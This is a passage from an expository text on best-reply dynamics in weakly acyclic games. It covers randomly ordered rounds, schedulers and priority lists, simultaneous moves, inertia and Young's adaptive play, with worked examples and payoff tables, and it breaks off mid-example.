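Play now starts at (0,0,Q), and each player moves once per round, in a new random order each round. Player 1 has at most two turns before player 3's next turn. Player 2 only copies player 1, so the higher of their two numbers rises only when player 1 moves, and by one step at a time. Neither number can therefore be above 2 when player 3 moves. If both are still 0, player 3 keeps Q, and play is again at (0,0,Q) just after a turn of player 3. Otherwise player 3 switches to I.

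While player 3 plays I, players 1 and 2 can move only to 0. Player 3 keeps playing I until both are at 0, then switches to Q. This returns play to (0,0,Q), again just after player 3's turn, so the same argument repeats and the players never reach (3,3,Q).

Fresh rounds fail here under every possible sequence of orders, so even a chairman who knew the game and chose the order of each round could not bring the players to equilibrium. The best the chairman could do is call 3-1-2 in one round and 1-2-3 in the next, which takes players 1 and 2 to (2,2), two moves from the end, before player 3 interrupts them. Play also fails to reach equilibrium from fifteen of the sixteen profiles with I, whatever the orders. The exception is (3,3,I), where player 3 can end play by moving first.

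The ladder must have three steps, because the two rounds just described would reach the top if it were at 2. Giving everyone more turns per round does not restore the guarantee in general. If each player gets k turns in a randomly ordered round, player 1 can have up to 2k turns between two consecutive turns of player 3, so the guarantee fails in the same way on a ladder with 2k + 1 steps.

Independent draws do reach the equilibrium, as the theorem requires. The next six draws from (0,0,Q) are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 with probability 3⁻⁶ = 1/729. The chance of completing a climb is much higher, because drawing a player with nothing to gain leaves the profile unchanged. At each of the five profiles between the bottom and the top, one player could continue the climb and player 3 could interrupt it, and each is equally likely to be drawn first. A climb that has begun therefore succeeds with probability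 (½)⁵ = 1/32.

The average wait is 397.5 turns, which is finite but long for a game with 32 profiles. From (0,0,Q), a climb takes three turns on average to begin and another 93/32 to end in success or interruption. With probability 1/2, it is interrupted when only player 1 has left 0, and play then takes six turns on average to return to (0,0,Q). With probability 15/32, it is interrupted when both players have left 0, and the return takes 7.5 turns on average. One attempt, including any return, therefore takes 3 + 93/32 + 3 + 225/64 ≈ 12.4 turns on average, and the expected number of attempts is 32.

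### Where rounds are enough

A version of the graph from the first section has an arrow from profile s to profile t if at least one order of a single round takes the players from s to t. Fresh rounds reach an equilibrium with probability 1 from every start exactly when every profile has a path to an equilibrium in this graph. The proof for independent draws carries over, with n! possible orders per round in place of n possible players per turn. Checking the condition directly soon becomes impractical, since ten players can move in 3,628,800 orders, but several simpler conditions are sufficient.

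Acyclic games are the easiest case. If a round starts away from equilibrium, some player can gain by changing action. That player will do so when their turn comes, unless someone else has changed action first. Either way, at least one player changes action in the round. A best-reply path in an acyclic game with N profiles has at most N − 1 moves, so the players reach an equilibrium within N − 1 rounds. This holds for any order of play, including a fixed rotation.

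In a two-player game with unique best replies, the order of moves hardly matters. Once one player has moved, that player is at a best reply, so only the other can gain by moving. Heinrich and colleagues point out that independent draws and a fixed rotation then lead through the same profiles, and that random draws only add delays, which double the expected time. Fresh rounds also lead through the same profiles, with shorter delays. If such a game has a best-reply cycle, each profile on it has only one arrow out, which continues the cycle, so the game cannot be weakly acyclic. Every weakly acyclic game of this kind is therefore acyclic, which is why the counterexample above needed a third player.

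This equivalence fails when a player has tied best replies. In Apt and Simon's two-by-three game from the last section, whether play ends depends on which of two best replies the column player chooses. But if players break ties at random, a weakly acyclic two-player game will still reach an equilibrium in fresh rounds, because only tie-breaking can affect the path after the first move.

Another class, games solvable by removing never-best replies, allows cycles and any number of players. A never-best reply is an action that is not a best reply to any combination of the others' actions. Removing some or all of these actions may make other actions never-best replies in the smaller game. A game is in this class if repeating the removal leaves only equilibria.

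Suppose the removal takes m stages. In the first round, each player moves once and chooses a best reply, which cannot be an action removed at the first stage, so by the end of the round everyone's action belongs to the game left after that stage. In the second round, all players reply to actions in this smaller game, so nobody ends the round with an action removed at the second stage. By the same reasoning, only equilibria are left after m rounds. The argument works for any order within each round, so it covers both fixed rotations and orders drawn at random each round.

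Apt and Simon prove that these games are weakly acyclic in a similar way, with a scheduler that always picks the player who has gone longest without playing a best reply. Their example is the beauty contest, in which more than two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average share a prize. Milchtaich (2017), in *Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games*, proves the same result with a weak potential. The height of an action is the last stage that it survives, and the potential of a profile is the average height of its actions. Away from equilibrium, a player whose action has the lowest height can always switch to a best reply with a greater height, so some player can always make progress. The argument by rounds also shows that giving everyone a turn is enough to ensure this progress.

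Finally, the guarantee holds with rounds in any weakly acyclic game if the players have inertia, meaning a positive chance of keeping an action that they could improve on. Suppose that a player who could gain stays put with probability q, independently at each turn, where 0 < q < 1. Then in any round, the probability that only the next player on a shortest path to equilibrium moves is at least (1 − q)·q^(n−1). Several such rounds in a row can follow the whole path, one step per round, so by the block argument play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. In the ladder game, player 3 can keep playing Q long enough for the others to climb. With inertia, the guarantee holds even when players move in a fixed rotation, and the next section shows that it also holds when they all move at once.

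### What research on random rounds has measured

Researchers have studied randomly ordered rounds, but mainly to find out how good the outcome is after a short time. In *Convergence and Approximation in Potential Games*, Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos distinguish a "random walk", in which each mover is drawn independently, from a "random one-round walk", in which everyone moves once in a random order. They credit the model to earlier work by Mirrokni and Vetta. Mirrokni gives the same definitions in *Approximation Algorithms for Distributed and Selfish Agents* (2005).

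Both works apply them to the cut game. The players are points in a network with weighted links, and each chooses one of two sides. A player's payoff is the total weight of the links to players on the other side. The cut is the total weight of all links between the sides. Whenever a player gains by switching, the cut rises by the same amount, so the game is acyclic and every reasonable order ends at an equilibrium. From some starting profiles, however, even the shortest path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so the size of the cut after a round or two is a more useful measure than the time to equilibrium.

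After one randomly ordered round, the expected cut is at least one-eighth of the largest possible. Suppose a player has d neighbours and links of total weight w. The number of neighbours who move before the player, k, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d. Just after the player moves, links worth at least w/2 cross the cut, because otherwise the player would have chosen the other side. Only neighbours who move later can reduce this. Given k, each neighbour moves later with probability (d − k)/d, so the expected loss is at most w(d − k)/d. The expected weight still crossing at the end of the round is therefore at least w(k/d − ½), or zero if that is negative. Averaging over k gives at least w/8. Summing over players counts every link twice on both sides of the comparison, so the expected cut is at least one-eighth of the total weight of all links.

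A fixed order can do far worse than a random one. Mirrokni's example is a line of n players in which each link is very slightly heavier than the one before it. All the players start on the same side and move in order along the line. Player 1 crosses over to be apart from player 2. Player 2 then crosses too, because its link to player 3, who is still on the starting side, is heavier than its link to player 1. Every later player except the last does the same, so the first round ends with only one link between the two sides. Each further round adds one more. With 1,000 players, ten rounds in this order cut 10 of the 999 links, while one random round cuts at least an eighth of the total weight on average, equivalent to about 125 links.

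Mirrokni extends the result to independent draws by looking only at each player's last turn. After about 3n log n draws, everyone has almost certainly had a turn, and the last turns come in a uniformly random order, just as in one random round. The expected cut is again at least a constant fraction of the largest cut.

These results support shuffling the order when time is short. They don't establish whether fresh rounds reach an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, because every order reaches one in a cut game. Work on games with cycles used independent draws instead. Goemans and colleagues, who call the first section's traps "sink equilibria", note that a long enough random sequence of best replies ends in one with probability as close to 1 as desired. This depends on how the sequence is randomized. In the ladder game, the only sink equilibrium is (3,3,Q), and fresh rounds from (0,0,Q)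 never reach it.

### Schedulers designed for the game

Apt and Simon study games in which a scheduler, rather than chance, determines who moves next. The scheduler can use the whole history of play and always picks a player who is not at a best reply. That player chooses which better reply to make. A game "respects" a scheduler if play under it always ends, whichever better replies the players choose. In a second version of the definition, the players always choose best replies.

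Apt and Simon sort schedulers by how much information they use. A state-based scheduler chooses a player using only the current profile. A set-based scheduler uses only the set of players who are not at a best reply. A local scheduler is a set-based one that also meets a consistency condition. If it picks a player from some set, it also picks that player from any subset that includes them.

That condition means that the scheduler follows a fixed priority list. The player it picks when all n players could gain is first on the list, the player it picks from the rest is second, and so on. By the consistency condition, the scheduler must then pick the highest-listed player from any set of players. Unlike with a fixed rotation, the scheduler starts again from the top of the list after every move.

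The simpler kinds are much easier to write down. For n players with k actions each, the number of cases that a scheduler's instructions must cover is:

| Scheduler | Cases to cover | With 10 players and 3 actions |
|---|---|---|
| General | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| State-based | kⁿ | 59,049 |
| Set-based | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Local | n | 10 |

A scheduler that knows the history of play has no advantage over one that knows only the current profile. Apt and Simon prove this by working backwards from the equilibria. They start with the set of all equilibria and repeatedly add any profile at which some player's better replies all lead into the set. If the set eventually includes every profile, a state-based scheduler can ensure that play ends by picking that player at each one. Otherwise, at any profile left out, every player who could be picked has a better reply that leads to another profile left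 out, so play can go on for ever whatever the scheduler remembers.

When best replies are unique, applying the same procedure to them adds the profiles one move from equilibrium, then those two moves away, and so on. It eventually includes every profile if and only if the game is weakly acyclic. Every weakly acyclic game with unique best replies therefore respects some state-based scheduler, provided that the players make best replies. Apt and Simon also show that, in a finite game, the scheduler can handle players who choose better replies that aren't the best by picking the same player until that player reaches a best reply, then continuing as before.

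Set-based schedulers are weaker. Apt and Simon combine two three-player games, each with a cycle that play can leave at only one profile. Players 2 and 3 can gain at both of these profiles, but to leave the cycle, player 3 has to move in one game and player 2 in the other. A set-based scheduler picks who moves based only on the set of players who can gain, so it picks the same player at both profiles and cannot leave both cycles.

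Priority lists are weaker still. In another of their games, play can escape from three cycles only if player 3 moves before player 2, player 2 before player 1, and player 1 before player 3. A set-based scheduler can meet all three conditions, but no list can, because the conditions are circular.

A priority list can still succeed where rounds fail. If the list in the ladder game ranks player 1 first, player 2 second and player 3 last, player 3 moves only when neither of the others can gain by moving. Under Q, players 1 and 2 therefore climb to the top without interruption. Under I, they both return to 0 before player 3 switches to Q. Every starting profile leads to (3,3,Q). The list succeeds because it can keep player 3 waiting as long as necessary, which rounds cannot do.

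Rounds can also reach an equilibrium when lists fail to. Apt and Simon give a three-player game, solvable by removing never-best replies, in which the lists 1-2-3 and 2-1-3 allow endless play. Player 3 is last on both lists and may never move, because players 1 and 2 can keep responding to each other forever. Rounds guarantee player 3 a turn, so they reach the game's equilibrium whatever order the players move in. Neither method is better for all weakly acyclic games, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of the game.

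### How much a scheduler saves

Apt and Simon also compare how long it takes to find an equilibrium with and without a scheduler. A weakly acyclic game with n players and at most k actions each has at most kⁿ profiles, and a shortest path to an equilibrium visits each profile at most once.

Suppose each player has at most one better reply at any profile. A search for that path that follows every possible sequence of moves may have to consider n movers at each of up to kⁿ steps, so its bound is of the order of n^(kⁿ). If the game respects a scheduler, it also respects a state-based one, under which play cannot return to an earlier profile. If it did, the players could repeat the same moves for ever and play would never end. Play therefore ends within about kⁿ steps.

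For three players with two actions each, the bounds are 8 and 3⁸ = 6,561. For three players with four actions each, they are 64 and 3⁶⁴, which is more than 10³⁰. This comparison overstates the advantage of a scheduler, because the larger bound applies to a search that does not recognise profiles it has already visited. A search that marks visited profiles needs to examine each one only once and try at most n moves from it, so it takes at most n·kⁿ steps. Play under independent draws keeps no record of visited profiles, and the general bound on its expected wait, L·n^L, grows like the larger bound when the distance L approaches kⁿ.

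A state-based scheduler can also be hard to find. Constructing one by working backwards requires examining all the profiles and knowing every player's payoffs. In *Social Network Games*, Simon and Apt study games in which people choose products under the influence of their neighbours. They show that even deciding whether such a game respects a scheduler is co-NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

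Designed orders are more practical where the structure of a game suggests one. In Milchtaich's 1996 congestion games, a fixed rotation can cycle, as the last section showed. Apt and Simon report a result by Brokkelkamp and de Vries that best replies in these games nevertheless reach an equilibrium under every priority list. In Milchtaich's three-player example, the list 1-2-3 leads from (2,1,1) through (3,1,1) and (3,3,1) to the equilibrium (2,3,1), because player 1 moves again at (3,3,1), whereas the rotation would call player 3.

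The order in which players move can also reduce the number of steps. Apt and Simon cite work by Kawald and Lenzner on n players who rewire the links of a tree-shaped network to shorten their distances to others. Arbitrary sequences of improving moves can take on the order of n³ steps, but a suitable scheduler reduces this to the order of n log n.

Apt and Simon's example has players arranged in a circle. Each player may abstain for a payoff of 0, or pick an option and get 1 if it matches the previous player's choice and −1 if it does not. Best replies reach an equilibrium in at most 2n − 2 moves under the priority list that follows the circle, and they eventually reach one under any other priority list. But with more than two players who share an option, some set-based schedulers let play continue forever. Play starts with one player on the shared option and everyone else abstaining. The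 scheduler first picks the next player, who copies the choice, and then the original player, who goes back to abstaining. This moves the option one place round the circle, and the scheduler can repeat the pattern indefinitely.

Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, extend this approach to networks in which some links count for more than others and some players get a bonus for certain choices. For a single circle with bonuses or unequal weights in at most two places, they construct paths of fewer than 4n moves or, in some cases, at most 3n. With unequal weights and bonuses for more than two players, there may be no equilibrium. Their method specifies both who moves next and which better reply that player makes, so it requires more control than a scheduler has.

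## Why are simultaneous deviations left out of the guarantee?

Every scheduler so far has moved one player at a time, but often nobody enforces such turns. Drivers pick their routes on the same morning, and firms change their prices without waiting for one another. Bosshard (2016), in *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games*, points out that the usual convergence result for potential games implicitly assumes that players move in sequence. For weakly acyclic games the assumption is explicit, since the definition refers only to paths on which one player moves at each step. If several players move at once, they can leave these paths.

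### Replying to actions that the others are giving up

When one player switches to a best reply, everyone else's action stays the same, so the player gets the payoff that made the switch attractive. When two players switch at once, each is replying to an action that the other is abandoning. The new profile differs from the old one in two players' actions, so no single best reply leads from one to the other, and a sequence of single-player best replies may not either.

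The simplest example is a coordination game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

At (A, B) both players can gain by switching. If either one switches alone, their choices match and play ends at an equilibrium, so no best-reply path leads from (A, B) to (B, A). If both switch at once, they arrive at (B, A), where both can gain again, and the next joint switch takes them back. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) uses this game to show that play need not converge when two players are always active. The game is acyclic, so one-at-a-time play reaches an equilibrium in any order, but simultaneous play can still fail to converge.

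The potential does not help, because it has to rise only when one player moves. In the coordination game it stays at its lowest value throughout the swapping. It can also fall, as in a game from Bosshard in which both players always receive the same payoff:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 2 |
| **b** | 3 | 1 |

The common payoff is a potential. At (b, b), the row player could raise it from 1 to 2 by switching to a, and the column player could raise it to 3 by switching to a. If both switch at once, they reach (a, a) and get 0. Both then want to return to b, so if they keep moving together, the payoff alternates between 0 and 1, although a move by one player alone from either profile would raise it to 2 or 3.

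Larger groups can overshoot in the same way. In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Suppose there are five players, four of them on the left. If one of the four moved to the right, the split would be three to two, which is an equilibrium. But all four have the same reason to move, and if they all do, everyone is on the right. In the next period everyone moves to the left, and they keep switching sides together. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) concludes that best-reply learning cannot converge in this game if the players remember only the last period.

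The lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2024) call simultaneous replies a Jacobi-type algorithm and replies in turn a Gauss–Seidel-type algorithm, after two classical methods for solving systems of equations. For finite games with an ordinal potential, the slides give a convergence theorem only for the Gauss–Seidel-type algorithm.

### The running example with everyone moving at once

In the three-player running example, suppose that everyone switches to a best reply at the same time, starting from (0,0,0):

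| Period | Profile | Players who can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | 2 |
| 1 | (0,1,0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1,1,0) | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | (1,0,1) | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | (1,1,0) | 2 and 3 |

In the first two periods only one player wants to move, so play follows the graph. At (1,1,0), player 3 switches to 1 because players 1 and 2 both play 1. That move alone would reach the equilibrium (1,1,1), but player 2 switches to 0 at the same time. At (1,0,1), player 2 switches back to 1 because player 3 now plays 1, and player 3 switches back to 0 because player 2 now plays 0. Play then alternates between these two profiles forever, even though each is one move away from the equilibrium.

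Simultaneous play ends up alternating between these two profiles from any starting profile other than (1,1,1). This includes (0,1,1), from which player 1 could have reached (1,1,1) by moving alone.

### Two players produce two separate sequences

With two players, it is possible to say exactly what goes wrong. Let aₜ and bₜ be their actions in period t. Player 1's action in period 2 depends only on player 2's action in period 1, which in turn depends only on player 1's action in period 0. Simultaneous play therefore consists of two sequences that never affect each other:

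- a₀, b₁, a₂, b₃, …
- b₀, a₁, b₂, a₃, …

In each sequence the players take turns, as they do under one-at-a-time play. If the game is weakly acyclic and best replies are unique, it is also acyclic, as the last section showed, so each sequence settles at an equilibrium. If both sequences settle at the same equilibrium, play settles there too. If they settle at different equilibria, (a, b′) and (a′, b), play alternates between (a, b) and (a′, b′), each of which pairs one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from the other. In the coordination game, one sequence is at (A, A) and the other is at (B, B).

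Simultaneous play therefore always reaches the equilibrium in a two-player weakly acyclic game with unique best replies and a single equilibrium. This is not true with three players, since the running example has only one equilibrium and simultaneous play fails to reach it.

In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove that simultaneous best replies usually fail to converge when two players have many actions. They draw the potential of every profile independently from a continuous distribution. For any ε between 0 and 1, if there are enough actions, play enters a cycle of two profiles within log ε / log(3/4) periods with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 16 periods.

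Both sequences tend to stop after trying only a few of the many available actions, because a player's best reply already has an unusually high potential. Suppose player 1 has just picked the best of m − 1 new values in a column. Player 2 compares that value with at most m − 2 new values in the row. Player 1's value is the largest with probability at least (m − 1)/(2m − 3), which is more than one half. If it is, player 2's best reply is the action that player 1 was replying to, and the sequence has reached an equilibrium.

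The sequences can also stop at many different equilibria. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, study games in which the two players always receive the same randomly drawn payoff. With n actions each, such a game has n²/(2n − 1) pure equilibria on average, or about 25 for n = 50. With so many equilibria, two sequences with different starting points rarely end at the same one.

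### Three or more players in potential games

With three players, each reply depends on two other people's actions, so play no longer splits into independent sequences. The result is reversed in simulations by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, where simultaneous best replies usually reached an equilibrium when the players' payoffs were identical or nearly so. They ran 1,000 random three-player games, with 50 actions per player, at each level of payoff correlation tested. At correlations of 0.9 or more, reaching an equilibrium consistently took fewer than 100 periods. Runs with 100 actions, and with four players, showed the same pattern. Simultaneous replies were also roughly a thousand times faster than softmax policy gradient, a standard machine learning method, and ended at equilibria with only slightly lower payoffs.

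There is no proof yet for three or more players, and any such theorem could cover only typical games. For example, suppose the coordination game gains a third player who has one action that is always best and whose choice doesn't affect the others. The result is a three-player potential game in which the first two players can still swap forever. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes a less artificial game, where best replies converge in any order if everyone eventually gets a turn, but simultaneous best replies may not.

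### Inertia restores the guarantee

Play in these examples fails to converge because every player who can gain always moves. If each player sometimes stays put instead, then in some periods only one of them will switch. Young proved in 2004 that this is enough for play to converge.

**Theorem.** In each period, let every player i independently update with probability pᵢ, where 0 < pᵢ < 1, and otherwise keep the old action. A player who updates switches to a best reply to the current profile, choosing at random among ties. Then, in every finite weakly acyclic game, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting profile.

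The separate probability for each player follows the statement by Johnston and colleagues, who credit the result to Young. The proof needs only one change to the block argument for independent draws. The chance that player i is the only one to update in a given period is

pᵢ × (the product of 1 − pⱼ over all other players j).

Each player has a positive chance of being the only one to update. Let δ be the smallest of these chances. If all n players update independently with the same probability p, then δ = p(1 − p)^(n−1).

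In the block argument, δ now replaces 1/n. If best replies are unique, the probability that play has not reached an equilibrium after t blocks of L periods is therefore at most (1 − δ^L)^t, where L is again the largest distance to an equilibrium. This bound tends to zero as t grows. If players choose uniformly among up to k tied best replies, δ/k replaces δ.

Inertia thus ensures that single moves keep happening by chance. The practical advantage, according to *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), is that the players don't have to agree before the game on who will update when. The value of p must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because at p = 1 nobody hesitates and δ is zero, and at p = 0 nobody ever moves.

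### How long the wait is

In the coordination game, mismatched players coordinate in a given period exactly when one updates and the other does not, which has probability 2p(1 − p). If both update, they move to the other mismatch, and if neither does, they stay where they are. Either way, they have the same probability of coordinating in the next period, so the expected wait is 1/(2p(1 − p)) periods.

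The running example takes slightly more work. Let W be the expected wait from (1,1,0). Players 2 and 3 can both gain there. With probability p(1 − p) only player 3 updates and play ends, and with the same probability only player 2 updates, which leads to (1,0,0). From there, play needs three moves, each by the only player who can gain, to return to (1,1,0), so the expected wait is 3/p + W. If both update, play goes to (1,0,1), where again one player's move ends play, the other's leads to (1,0,0), and a joint move leads back to (1,1,0). The wait from (1,0,1) is therefore also W, and

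W = 1 + (1 − p)²W + p²W + p(1 − p)(3/p + W).

This gives W = (4 − 3p)/(p(1 − p)). Two more moves lead from (0,0,0) to (1,1,0), so the wait from (0,0,0) is (6 − 5p)/(p(1 − p)).

| Updating probability p | Coordination game, from a mismatch | Running example, from (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 periods | 61.1 periods |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 50.5 | 106.1 |
| 0.999 | 500.5 | 1,006 |

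Both waits grow without limit as p approaches 1. They also grow as p approaches 0, because players then rarely move. The wait is shortest at p = 0.5 in the coordination game and at about p = 0.71 in the running example, where it is just under 12 periods. The best p is higher in the running example because a higher p speeds up the moves that only one player wants to make.

As with independent draws, the general bound from the proof is very loose. For the running example with p = 0.5, δ is 1/8 and L is 4, so the bound is 4·8⁴ = 16,384 periods, but the longest expected wait from any profile is 16 periods.

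In large groups the wait can be very long even at a moderate p. Penna and Viennot consider two groups in which every member wants to match the majority of the other group. Suppose each group has 300 players and p = 0.5. In the first group 200 players choose white and 100 choose black, and the second group has the opposite split. The 200 white players in the first group face a black majority and want to switch. About 100 of them do, which leaves 200 black and 100 white. The same happens in the second group with the colours reversed. The two groups have exchanged majorities, so each still faces a majority of the opposite colour.

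The number in the majority varies randomly around 200, but typically by only about eight, and the pattern breaks only if it falls to 150. Penna and Viennot prove that for any fixed p there are starting profiles of this kind from which the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of players. So with 600 players, the theorem's guarantee of eventual success may have little practical value.

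Their remedy is for players with many neighbours to update less often. Consider any network of players who want to match the majority of their neighbours, and let Δ be the largest number of neighbours any player has. Suppose everyone who can gain by switching does so with the same probability p, smaller than (1 − ε)/Δ for some ε > 0. A player who can gain has more mismatched links than matched ones, so switching alone removes at least one mismatch. A neighbour who switches simultaneously may cancel this, but on average fewer than 1 − ε neighbours do so. Each player who can gain therefore reduces the expected number of mismatches by at least pε per period. If the network starts with m mismatched links, the expected wait until no player can gain is at most m/(pε).

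For the two groups of 300, p would have to be below 1/300. A p this small slows each player considerably, but it turns an exponential wait into a polynomial one. Choosing such a p also requires the players to know something about the network, which the theorem does not require.

### What simultaneous moves do and do not rule out

The definition of weak acyclicity counts only paths in which one player moves at a time, but play can still reach an equilibrium when players move simultaneously. In *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) also use a definition that counts only single moves, though to better replies, and they study processes in which all players choose simultaneously in every period. In one of these, players mostly repeat an established action and occasionally try another at random. If they experiment rarely enough, play is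 at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired at any sufficiently late time. Players also choose simultaneously in adaptive play, the subject of the next section.

Having all players update simultaneously in every period fails in the coordination game, but it works in some classes of games, including those solvable by removing never-best replies. The last section's argument for rounds also applies when everyone moves at once, because it doesn't rely on players knowing what the others have just switched to. If the removal takes m stages, all players are at an equilibrium after m periods.

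Simultaneous moves can reach an equilibrium that single moves cannot, as in the following constructed game. Player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, each from 0 and 1, and player 3 chooses c from 0, 1 and 2. A player's payoff is 1 for a best reply and 0 otherwise.

- If c = 0, players 1 and 2 want to match each other.
- If c = 1, player 1 wants 0 and player 2 wants 1.
- If c = 2, player 1 wants 1 and player 2 wants 0.
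- Player 3 wants c = 0 at (a, b) = (0,1), c = 2 at (1,0), and c = 1 when a = b.

The only equilibrium is (1,0,2). Suppose play starts at (0,1,0) and one player moves at a time. Player 1 or player 2 switches to match the other. Player 3 then switches to c = 1, the player who made the first switch reverses it, and player 3 returns to c = 0, which brings play back to (0,1,0). At every step after the first, only one player can gain by switching, so no scheduler can break this cycle, and the game is not weakly acyclic.

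If players 1 and 2 both switch at (0,1,0), however, play moves to (1,0,0). Player 3 can then switch to c = 2, which takes play to the equilibrium (1,0,2). With inertia, this joint switch followed by player 3's solo move has positive probability each time play returns to (0,1,0). The equilibrium can also be reached from the other profiles, so play reaches it with probability 1. Some inertia is still necessary, because if everyone always moves, play goes from (0,1,0) to (1,0,0) and then alternates between (1,0,0) and (0,1,2).

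The converse of Young's theorem is therefore false when paths consist of single moves, although it holds for independent draws. This is why Yongacoglu and colleagues include joint moves in their graph. They describe weakly acyclic games as the largest class in which better replies with inertia are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. That is correct under their definition, which counts this last game as weakly acyclic.

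## What did Young prove about reaching equilibrium?

In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), published eleven years before his theorem on inertia, Young studied a process he called adaptive play. All players choose at once in every period, without inertia. They can still reach an equilibrium because each player knows only part of the recent history, and different players may know different parts.

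### Adaptive play

In adaptive play, each role in the game has its own large population, and a new person from it fills the role every period. Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, give the example of house buyers, who may never have faced their current rivals but have heard how some earlier sales went and expect people to behave as they did then.

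The process depends on two whole numbers, the memory length m and the sample size k, which is at most m. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each player independently draws k of the last m plays at random, without drawing the same play twice.
2. The player works out how often people in the other roles chose each action in those k plays.
3. The player chooses an action with the highest expected payoff against those frequencies, at random if there are several.
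4. Everyone acts at the same time. The new profile joins the memory and the oldest one drops out.

The draws may favour some plays over others, as long as every possible sample has a positive chance of being drawn. Since players now reply to frequencies, the sizes of their payoffs matter, not just how they rank. With m = k = 1, everyone replies to the last profile, which is the simultaneous play that failed in the last section.

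A convention is a memory that contains the same strict equilibrium m times. Every sample then contains only that equilibrium, and each player's only best reply is to repeat their part of it, so play never leaves a convention. Jensen, Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2003), in *The Evolution of Conventions under Incomplete Information*, point out that, conversely, any state of the memory that play is certain to stay in forever is a convention, because players with tied best replies would eventually choose a different one.

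### A small example

Take the coordination game from the last section, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Let m = 3 and k = 1, so that each player copies the other role's action from one of the last three plays. Suppose the first three plays were all (A, B). One possible continuation is:

| Period | Memory before play | Chance that row plays B | Chance that column plays B | Play |
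|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (A,B), (A,B), (A,B) | 1 | 0 | (B,A) |
| 5 | (A,B), (A,B), (B,A) | 2/3 | 1/3 | (B,B) |
| 6 | (A,B), (B,A), (B,B) | 2/3 | 2/3 | (B,B) |
| 7 | (B,A), (B,B), (B,B) | 2/3 | 1 | (B,B) |

After period 7 the memory contains only (B, B), which is a convention. The crucial period is the fifth, when both players choose at the same time but only one changes action. The column player samples the latest play and switches to B, while the row player samples an older one and stays at B. If both had replied to the latest play, they would have swapped actions again and returned to (A, B).

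This sequence has probability 2/9 × 4/9 × 2/3 = 16/243. The mirror-image sequence, which ends at (A, A), is equally likely, so the players have about a 13% chance of reaching a convention in these four periods.

### The theorem and its condition

Each profile has a shortest path to a strict equilibrium. Let L be the length of the longest of these shortest paths. Jensen and colleagues report Young's theorem as follows.

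**Theorem.** If a finite game is weakly acyclic and k ≤ m/(L + 2), then adaptive play reaches a convention with probability 1 from every initial memory.

"Weakly acyclic" has Young's meaning here, which allows arrows between tied best replies, so all the paths end at strict equilibria. The memory must be at least three times as long as the sample in the coordination game, because L = 1, and at least six times as long in the three-player running example, because L = 4.

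The proof constructs a sequence of samples that leads from any memory to a convention. The sequence may be very unlikely, but it has positive probability, which is all the proof requires.

The sequence starts with k periods in which every player draws the same sample, the k plays made just before the sequence began. Since the sample doesn't change, each player can give the same reply in all k periods, which produces k identical plays of some profile. If that profile is a strict equilibrium, the players only need to keep sampling the latest k plays until the profile fills the memory.

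Otherwise, there is a best-reply path from that profile to a strict equilibrium, and the players can follow it one run at a time. For the next k periods, the player who moves first on the path samples the run that has just ended and gives the best reply to it. Everyone else samples again the plays that led to their current action, and so repeats it. This produces a new run of k identical plays that differs from the previous run only in the first player's action. The players take each later step of the path in the same way.

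The running example shows who has to sample what. Suppose the first run consists of (0,0,0), from which the path to equilibrium has three moves:

| Run | Profile | Player 1 samples | Player 2 samples | Player 3 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | Starting sample | Starting sample | Starting sample |
| 1 | (0,1,0) | Starting sample | Run 0 | Starting sample |
| 2 | (1,1,0) | Run 1 | Run 0 | Starting sample |
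| 3 | (1,1,1) | Run 1 | Run 0 | Run 2 |

When everyone replied to the current profile, play went wrong at (1,1,0) because player 2 switched to 0 just as player 3 switched to 1. In run 3, player 2's sample still comes from run 0, where player 1 chose 0, so player 2's best reply is to keep playing 1. Old information therefore has the same effect as inertia, although every player responds to their sample in every period.

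The table also shows where the condition on k comes from. A player who moves last on the path, or not at all, needs the starting sample until the end. That sample, the first run and up to L further runs make L + 2 blocks of k plays, and a memory of (L + 2)k plays has room for all of them. (The argument works with one play fewer, because the last play of the last run doesn't have to be in the memory when the players draw their samples.)

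The sequence takes k periods for the first run, at most Lk for the path, and m − k to fill the rest of the memory, for a total of at most m + Lk. In the coordination game this bound is four periods, the length of the example above. Because there are finitely many possible memories, the chance of success has a positive lower bound that holds for all of them. The block argument then applies as before, with blocks of m + Lk periods.

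We can tell little from this argument about how long people would take to reach equilibrium in practice. Arieli and Young show in *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Evolution in Population Games* that, for a related better-reply process, this time can grow exponentially with the size of the population.

### When players see too much

If k = m, all the players see the whole memory, and the theorem can fail even in a two-by-two game. Khan (2021), in *Evolution of conventions in games between behavioural rules*, takes this example from Young's 1998 book:

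| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, √2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | √2, 1 |

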